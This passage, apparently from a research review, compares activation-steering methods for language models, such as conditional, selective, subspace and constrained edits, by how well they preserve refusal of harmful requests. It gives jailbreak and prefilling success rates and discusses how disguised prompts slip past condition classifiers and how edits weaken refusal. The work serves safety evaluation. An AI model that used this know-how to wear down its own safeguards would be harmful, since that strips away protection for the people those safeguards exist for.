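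They used the switch to add refusal and tested it on 450 harmful prompts from SorryBench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. In a Qwen 1.5 model, the refusal rate rose by 45.8 percentage points to 90.7 percent on harmful prompts and stayed at 2.2 percent on harmless ones. In OLMo 7B, it rose by 53.1 points to 86.2 percent on harmful prompts, but it also rose from 0.8 to 6.0 percent on harmless ones.

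However, Alpaca instructions are easy to tell apart from harmful requests, so these false refusal rates may be optimistic. Lee and colleagues also built conditions for single topics and made the model refuse everything outside the topic. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are closer in meaning to the other topics. A condition for harm should therefore have the most trouble distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that are otherwise similar.

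*AlphaSteer* reports a comparison in which a model under conditional steering scored 0 percent on a mathematics test, presumably because the condition matched the mathematics questions and the model refused them.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* shows more clearly what a fairly good condition can achieve. It amplifies a refusal feature either on every prompt or only on prompts that a classifier labels unsafe. The WildGuard test set in the table contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

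| | No edit | Always on | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

On WildGuard, the conditional edit kept 73 percent of the gain in refusals of unsafe prompts and only 5 percent of the increase in false refusals. It also avoided nearly all the damage to general ability.

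### Using a condition to protect refusal

Conditional steering is easy to reverse. Lee and colleagues point out that flipping the comparison applies the edit to exactly the prompts that it previously left alone. A developer could therefore detect harmful prompts and withhold a trait edit from them. How much refusal this preserves depends on how many harmful prompts the condition misses:

attack success = a₀ + m (a₁ − a₀)

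If a condition meant to keep an edit off harmful prompts misses a share m of them, the attack success rate would be a₀ + m(a₁ − a₀), where a₀ is the rate without the edit and a₁ is the rate with it. The compliance edit that Xiong and colleagues tested raised Llama 3's rate on HarmBench from 2 to 38.5 percent. If the condition missed 30 percent of those prompts, the rate would be 2 + 0.3 × 36.5, or about 13 percent.

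That miss rate is plausible for disguised requests. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) tested two classifiers for deciding when to steer Llama 2 7B. A linear probe on the model's activations labelled 67 percent of the adversarial test set unsafe, and Llama Guard 2, a separate 8-billion-parameter model, labelled 70 percent unsafe. Some of the remaining prompts were not clearly harmful, so counting them all as misses overstates the error rate. But the formula holds only if the missed prompts are no easier to jailbreak than the rest. If a disguise gets past both the condition and the model's own refusal, the true rate would be higher than the formula gives.

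The separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, was much less likely than the probe to flag ordinary prompts. It labelled every request in MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, as safe, while the probe labelled only 80 percent safe. But using Llama Guard 2 roughly doubled the number of parameters held in memory, whereas the probe added almost no overhead.

The layer at which the prompt is checked also matters. Xiong and colleagues found that harmful prompts can resemble harmless ones after the edited layer, so a check there could miss them. Checking at an earlier layer avoids this, but early layers may not contain enough information. Stickland and colleagues placed their probe at layer 20 of 32 because probes at lower layers worked poorly. Editing layers before the probe requires a first pass without the edit, which takes extra time.

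In the implementation by Lee and colleagues, once a condition is met, the edit stays on for everything the model computes afterwards. This is sensible when the edit adds refusal. But if the edit changes a trait, a harmless opening message could switch it on and leave it active when a harmful request arrives later in the conversation, so the developer would need to check the condition again at every turn.

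The condition for applying an edit also has to concern harm, since restricting Siu and colleagues' hallucination edit to prompts like those it was meant for did not protect refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. Conditional edits could also have side effects within the behavior they targeted. In Qwen2.5 7B, Siu and colleagues found that an edit that reduced implicit bias could make explicit bias worse.

### Editing only some tokens

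A condition can apply to each token separately. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear classifier trained to separate replies that show a trait from replies that show its opposite. The classifier gives a direction and a boundary. If a token's projection onto the direction is above the boundary, the token already shows the trait, and the method leaves it unchanged.

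They tried two ways of editing the other tokens. One moves the projection to a fixed target. The other adds 2α(m − ρ), which for α = 1 reflects the token to the same distance on the far side of the boundary. Suppose m = 2 and the target is 5:

| Original projection | After moving to the target | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Reflection barely changes a token just below the boundary, so a slightly misplaced boundary does less harm.

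Herbster and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B with system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. They built each vector from 50 training scenarios and compared the two selective methods with adding a fixed vector to every token. All three methods largely restored honesty and compassion, but they differed in longer conversations, of 5 turns for honesty and 10 for compassion. The fixed vector caused the most repetition and reflection the least. Both selective methods kept the text coherent, while the fixed vector made it less coherent as the conversation went on under the compassion edit.

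The selective edits failed where the boundary was in the wrong place. In Llama, ordinary tokens from general test questions fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the honesty edit acted on text unrelated to honesty. Moving tokens to the target lowered the model's general ability, while reflection largely avoided this loss.

Herbster and colleagues leave refusal to future work. Their method doesn't protect it, because the boundary concerns only the trait, and they chose the edit's strength to increase the trait while keeping the text coherent. The method would edit tokens that score low on compassion even in a harmful request. Under either method, the tokens furthest below the boundary get the largest edits, so a harmful request phrased coldly could receive a stronger edit than a friendly one. Protecting refusal would require a second rule that leaves a token unedited when it carries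 signs of a harmful request.

### Editing only some layers

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) restrict the layers instead of the inputs. At each layer, they project the mean activations of two contrasting sets of prompts onto a chosen direction, and they edit only the layers where the two projections have opposite signs. They reason that the model represents the feature clearly at those layers and that editing other layers mainly damages the text. The setup needs a few hundred prompts of each kind and doesn't require training the model.

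At the chosen layers, the method rotates the activation within a plane instead of adding a vector. For example, rotating (3, 4, 2) by 90 degrees in the plane of the first two entries gives (−4, 3, 2). The third entry doesn't change, and the length stays √29. In eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the method kept perplexity within its limit at every angle tested.

The sign rule depends on where zero lies. Two groups with mean projections of 0.1 and −0.1 pass the test, while groups at 5 and 1 fail it despite being much further apart. Marshall and colleagues described this reference-point problem for refusal. Subtracting the overall mean at each layer would make the rule less arbitrary, but the means of two equal-sized groups would then have opposite signs at every layer where they differ at all. The user would need to set a minimum gap between the means instead.

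Choosing layers this way preserves fluency and general ability but not refusal. Dang and Ngo tested how effectively steering weakens refusal, and in several models their method weakened it more than earlier methods did.

A developer whose edit is not meant to change refusal could avoid the layers where refusal is most prominent. But Li and colleagues' trait edits worked best in those layers, so avoiding them would probably remove much of the edit's effect, and an edit at an earlier layer could still affect refusal.

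### Training a model to tolerate an edit

Stickland and colleagues changed the model instead of the edit. Their method, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes the model so that its replies to ordinary prompts stay the same when someone adds a steering vector. In some training steps, they pick a vector and a random strength, run the model with that edit on a harmless prompt, and reduce the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the original model without the edit. Other steps use no edit, so that the model also works normally without steering.

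Training a model to ignore an edit could make the edit useless. Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreak prompts, and they think this is because the training data contained no such prompts. The method therefore depends on a clear difference between prompts where the edit should do nothing and prompts where it should work.

They used steering to make Llama 2 7B more resistant to jailbreaks. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), an ordinary safety training method. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, first on their own set of requests and jailbreaks and then on a stronger attack called prefilling, followed by the MT-Bench score out of 10.

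| Model | Edit strength | Jailbreak success | Prefilling success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Trained to tolerate edits | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| Trained to tolerate edits | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| Trained to tolerate edits | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| DPO only | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
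| Both kinds of training | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

At a strength of 0.75, the training recovered about a quarter of the conversational ability lost to the edit, with the same attack success. At 0.5, it recovered most of the loss. In the paper's table, the best method reduces attack success from 20.3 to 13.5 percent, or by about a third, although the paper's headline claim is that it prevents 44 percent of jailbreaks. DPO alone achieved nearly all of that reduction of a third.

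The developer does not need to know the exact vector in advance. Stickland and colleagues trained a model on vectors for concepts such as crime and anger, and it was also less disrupted by a vector against sycophancy than the original model was. This method requires fine-tuning the model and then testing it again, because the new weights may have changed its refusals even with the edit off.

To protect refusal, one would train the model on harmful prompts with trait vectors added and require it to keep its original refusals. This would be the reverse of what they did. It has the same coverage problem as a null-space constraint, since the model learns to keep refusing under the edit only on prompts like those in training.

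Preventative steering, a more recent technique, also combines steering with training. The developer adds a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the model itself learns less of the trait, then removes the vector before use. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with steering at inference, for two traits in three models. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed. But preventative steering against hallucination lowered attack success on HarmBench by 39 to 85 percentage points, far more than it reduced hallucination. Steering against sycophancy caused small shifts whose direction depended on the model and the safety test.

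## Unconstrained and constrained editing compared on the same models

Goyal and Daumé (EACL 2026) tested four kinds of vector on the same four models, with and without a constraint. They wanted the models to refuse fewer harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones, and these two kinds of refusal are very close.

### How explicit control changes a vector

The researchers edited Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B, using 256 training examples. They used four vectors. The first three are a mean difference, the weights of a linear probe, and a supervised vector trained to make the desired replies likely. The fourth, ReFT-r1, combines the probe's objective with that of the supervised vector and scales the edit by how strongly the activations already lie along the vector.

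Without explicit control, the positive examples are helpful answers to harmless requests, including some that look harmful. The negative examples are refusals of those harmful-looking requests. Explicit control adds refusals of truly harmful requests to the positive examples. Goyal and Daumé kept harmful answers out of the negative examples to avoid introducing harmful knowledge that could confound the comparison.

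Suppose the first entry of an activation measures refusal and the second measures how harmful the request is. Answered harmless requests have the activation (0, 0), refused harmless ones (1, 0) and refused harmful ones (1, 1). Without control, the positive examples are answered harmless requests and the negative examples are refused harmless ones, so the mean difference is (0, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 0). If refusals of harmful requests make up a third of the positive examples, it becomes (1/3, 1/3) − (1, 0) = (−2/3, 1/3). This vector still reduces refusal, and multiplying its strength by 1.5 brings the first entry back to −1. An additive edit applies the same vector to every request, so the extra examples can change the vector's direction but can't exempt harmful requests from the edit.

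Partial orthogonalization, Wang and colleagues' method, has built-in control because it removes the overlap with true refusal from the false-refusal direction. It then deletes the resulting direction from the activations, so it has no strength α. Wang and colleagues' formula is the safer one to implement, because the one in Goyal and Daumé's appendix seems to contain a misprint. In the earlier example with f = (0.6, 0.8, 0), r = (1, 0, 0) and λ = 1, Goyal and Daumé's version gives (−0.4, 0.8, 0), which isn't perpendicular to r.

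### Results with and without control

The table gives changes from the unedited model in percentage points. "Answers" is the share of harmless PHTest requests that the model answers, and "safety" is the share of replies to harmful requests that the judge, Llama Guard 2, classifies as safe.

| Model | Vector | Answers: no control | Answers: control | Plain safety: no control | Plain safety: control | Jailbreak safety: no control | Jailbreak safety: control |
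|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mean difference | +9 | +8 | −3 | −4 | −28 | −28 |
| | Linear probe | +7 | +10 | −1 | −10 | −27 | −30 |
| | Supervised | +10 | +4 | −7 | +1 | −32 | −19 |
| | ReFT-r1 | +7 | +5 | 0 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mean difference | +11 | +10 | −2 | −2 | −17 | −16 |
| | Linear probe | +10 | +10 | −2 | −3 | −15 | −14 |
| | Supervised | +10 | +4 | −2 | +5 | −22 | −5 |
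| | ReFT-r1 | +9 | +10 | −3 | −3 | −16 | −18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mean difference | +30 | +32 | −5 | −8 | −9 | −15 |
| | Linear probe | +32 | +29 | −6 | −8 | −10 | −8 |
| | Supervised | +29 | +16 | −8 | −3 | −14 | −9 |
| | ReFT-r1 | +31 | +28 | −5 | −7 | −11 | −11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mean difference | +18 | +18 | +4 | +4 | −16 | −16 |
| | Linear probe | +13 | +11 | +3 | +4 | −18 | −12 |
| | Supervised | +16 | +14 | +1 | +4 | −22 | −16 |
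| | ReFT-r1 | +15 | +15 | +4 | +4 | −15 | −15 |

Every edit made its model less safe under jailbreaks. With control, the edits changed Llama 3.1 8B's safety on plain harmful requests by between +1 and −10 points from 97 percent, so most of them would have passed a test that used only plain requests. Under jailbreaks, the same edits lowered its safety by 19 to 30 points from 55 percent.

For the mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1, control reduced the loss under jailbreaks by an average of only a quarter of a point. On plain requests, safety was lower with control in seven of the twelve comparisons for these vectors and higher in one. Most of the differences are small enough to be noise.

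These results may even make the controlled edits look better than they are. Goyal and Daumé used JailbreakBench both to build the controlled vectors and to test jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests. JailbreakBench contains only 100 harmful requests, so unless they added requests from elsewhere, the requests used to build the vectors must overlap with those used for testing.

They report that removing control neither increased efficacy nor reduced specificity further. With the supervised vector, however, removing control made all four models answer more harmless requests (by 2 to 13 points) and lose more safety under jailbreaks (by 5 to 17 points).

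That doesn't mean control separated the two behaviours. The supervised vector is trained only on positive examples, so with control, a single vector is trained to make both answers and refusals more likely. The share of hard OR-Bench prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell by 21 points with the controlled vector and rose by 32 with the uncontrolled one. For each point gained on PHTest, jailbreak safety fell by 4.8 points with the controlled vector and 3.2 with the uncontrolled one. In Qwen, the controlled vector cut the MMLU score from 62 to 33 percent and badly damaged fluency, so its small loss of jailbreak safety may be a result of the damage to the model.

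Partial orthogonalization did better. These are the rates before and after the edit:

| Model | PHTest answered | Hard OR-Bench answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 93% | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 91% | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 96% | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
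| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72% | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

With the constrained method, every model answered at least as many hard OR-Bench prompts as with the uncontrolled mean difference and lost no more safety on either kind of harmful request. But the advantage under jailbreaks was at most 6 points, and in Gemma the method gained only half as much on PHTest. The method also deletes part of the activation instead of adding a vector, so either this operation or the constraint could explain the improvement.

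Goyal and Daumé cannot tell these apart because they did not also delete the false-refusal direction without first removing the overlap. Wang and colleagues tested deletion with and without that step in Llama 2 7B and found that removing the overlap prevented most of the damage to refusal, but their figures cover only plain requests.

### Why control on plain requests fails under jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé attribute the failure to where jailbroken requests lie in activation space. They plotted Qwen's layer 20 activations at the last token along the two directions of greatest variation. Harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did, and the pattern was the same in the other models. A vector that moves harmless requests towards compliance would therefore do the same to jailbroken ones.

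An additive edit moves plain harmful requests just as far, so the explanation also needs a threshold. Suppose an edit lowers every refusal score by 0.6 in the earlier toy model, which refuses above 3:

| Request | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but wrongly refused | 3.4 | 2.8 | Answered |
| Harmful with a jailbreak | 3.5 | 2.9 | Answered |
| Plain harmful | 5.0 | 4.4 | Refused |

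This would also explain why explicit control achieved so little. Goyal and Daumé added plain harmful requests to the training examples, and the rule for choosing α used plain ones too. The model still refuses such requests after the edit, so including them does not lead the tuning procedure to reject the edit.

The plot is only suggestive evidence, because two groups that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in a third, in which case a better edit could treat them differently. Goyal and Daumé also didn't check whether the jailbroken requests that the edited models answered were the ones closest to the harmless requests. That check would need only the activations and the outcome for each prompt.

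The obvious remedy is to include jailbreak prompts in the tuning data, as *AlphaSteer* does, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new attacks. The problem also extends beyond refusal. When they steered the same models to trust supplied text over their own knowledge, accuracy barely changed if no text was supplied but fell by 10 to 25 points if the text was distracting.

### An edit confined to a refusal subspace

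In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied false refusals caused by emotional language. They put a sentence expressing calm or distress before each request and left the request unchanged. Distress raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 17 to 21 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6 to 23 percent in Qwen3 8B.

Their method first trains a probe at each layer to predict whether the model will refuse, and chooses the layer where the probe works best. It then selects the 32 sparse-autoencoder features whose directions are most aligned with the probe's. These directions span what Miao and colleagues call the refusal subspace. The method measures how much distress changes each of the 32 features on average, converts the changes into a vector v, and subtracts a multiple of it at the last token before the reply:

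h′ = h − ρv

The subspace-constrained edit must lie within a subspace, whereas Li and Kasneci's constrained ablation keeps the edit out of one. The subspace constraint is meant to protect unrelated abilities. Any protection for refusal of harmful requests has to come from the choice of v and ρ.

Miao and colleagues prove that the edit changes nothing perpendicular to the subspace at the edited layer, and argue that an edit along the single refusal direction has no such guarantee. But adding any fixed vector leaves everything perpendicular to that vector unchanged. An edit along one direction is therefore at least as confined, and the proof gives no reason to prefer the subspace. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish what happens in later layers.

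They compared the method with a prompt that discourages false refusals, with removal of the refusal direction, and with SCANS, which steers refusal-related activations. Two further baselines, SelfCD and AdaCD, adjust token probabilities as the model writes. All requests in this test included distress:

| Method | Llama: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Qwen: harmless refused | Qwen: harmful answered |
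|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21% | 0% | 23% | 1% |
| Prompt | 15% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed | 26% | 4% | 11% | 2% |
| SCANS | 11% | 5% | 16% | 3% |
| SelfCD | 5% | 32% | 3% | 18% |
| AdaCD | 8% | 5% | 11% | 1% |
| EmoRSS | 7% | 0% | 7% | 2% |

EmoRSS has the best balance in the table, but the differences in harmful compliance come from very few replies. The percentages are based on 128 harmful requests per model. The number Qwen answered rose from one to four, which could easily be chance. The number Llama answered stayed at zero, but a model with a true rate of 2.3 percent would still answer none about 5 percent of the time. Miao and colleagues state that their results do not rule out a loss of safety.

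At least one baseline also looks doubtful and may have used a poor refusal direction. Removing that direction made Llama refuse harmless requests more often, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that changing activations along the refusal direction strongly affected refusal in all 13 models they tested.

The edit without the projection onto selected features is the closest thing to an unconstrained version. In Llama, it cut false refusals to 2 percent with no harmful answers, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58 to 24 percent, about what guessing would give. Miao and colleagues conclude that the projection prevents collateral damage. But the selected features account for only 30 percent of the emotional shift along the refusal direction in Llama, so the unprojected edit was probably much longer at the same multiplier. A weaker unprojected edit might have matched EmoRSS without the loss of accuracy.

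The main results use ρ = 20 in Llama and 10 in Qwen, far beyond the shift that distress causes. Miao and colleagues tested random vectors only at ρ = 1, so they can't rule out that a random vector as long as the final edit would also reduce refusals. The results at ρ = 1 are also weak. Some of the percentages appear to be averages over three datasets, while others appear to be shares of all 128 harmless requests. Read as shares, they show no change from the random vector in either model and a drop in Qwen's refusals from 27 to 23 with EmoRSS.

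The strong edit also lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 65.0 to 61.5 percent. The paper's main comparison of general ability uses news summarisation for Qwen, and that score hardly changed.

### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should compare constrained and unconstrained edits at equal efficacy and tune the strength of each separately. With the linear probe in Llama 3.1 8B, the controlled edit reduced plain safety by 9 more points than the uncontrolled one, but it also produced a larger increase in the share of hard OR-Bench prompts answered (32 points versus 12). The extra safety loss may therefore come from a stronger edit.

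Comparing edits of equal length tests whether the constraint improved the direction or only shortened the vector. Two edits often can't be matched on both length and efficacy, because if the constraint removes part of the trait, the constrained edit must be longer to have the same effect. A paper can report both comparisons, but the one at equal efficacy matters more to someone choosing an edit.

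The tests should include both plain and adversarial prompts, since Goyal and Daumé's edits did well on one and badly on the other. Some of the attacks should be of kinds not used in tuning, because otherwise a good result may show only that the edit works against the attacks it was tuned on. The results should also include false refusals, since Li and colleagues found that steering can increase them too.

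| Condition | Goyal and Daumé | Miao and colleagues | Li and Kasneci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal efficacy | Close on PHTest for three vectors | No | Approximately, through a limit in training |
| Equal edit length | Not reported | Only for the random vector at ρ = 1 | Yes |
| Separately tuned strengths | Unclear | Not shown for the unprojected edit | No, but several strengths tested |
| Plain and adversarial prompts | Yes | No jailbreaks | Yes |
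| False refusals reported | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks unseen in tuning | Yes | None tested | Three of six |

Goyal and Daumé list one strength per method and model without saying whether it applies with control, without it, or both. Their experiments are good evidence that adding plain refusals to the training examples doesn't protect refusal under jailbreaks. The experiments don't show that constraints fail in general, because none of the constraints tested used jailbreak prompts or measurements of refusal under attack while the vector was being learned.

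Miao and colleagues show that a strong edit along refusal-related features can reduce false refusals while producing few harmful answers to undisguised requests. They do not show whether the subspace is responsible for this result or how the edited model behaves under jailbreaks. The jailbreak question matters more, because Goyal and Daumé's edits had a similar aim and also looked fairly safe on undisguised requests.

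Li and Kasneci meet more of the conditions than the others. But they didn't compare cleaning with the simpler alternative of adding a small push towards refusal to the original vector. They also leave open whether cleaning works for a behaviour as close to refusal as the one Goyal and Daumé targeted.

The studies' safety figures aren't comparable because the studies used different attacks and different judges. Unedited Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 45 percent of the time under Goyal and Daumé's jailbreaks, but only 1.5 percent of the time on average across Li and Kasneci's seven conditions. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so someone could compare the methods directly by applying constrained ablation to Goyal and Daumé's vectors in those models, matching the number of harmless requests answered, and running the same 2,500 jailbreak cases with the same judge.
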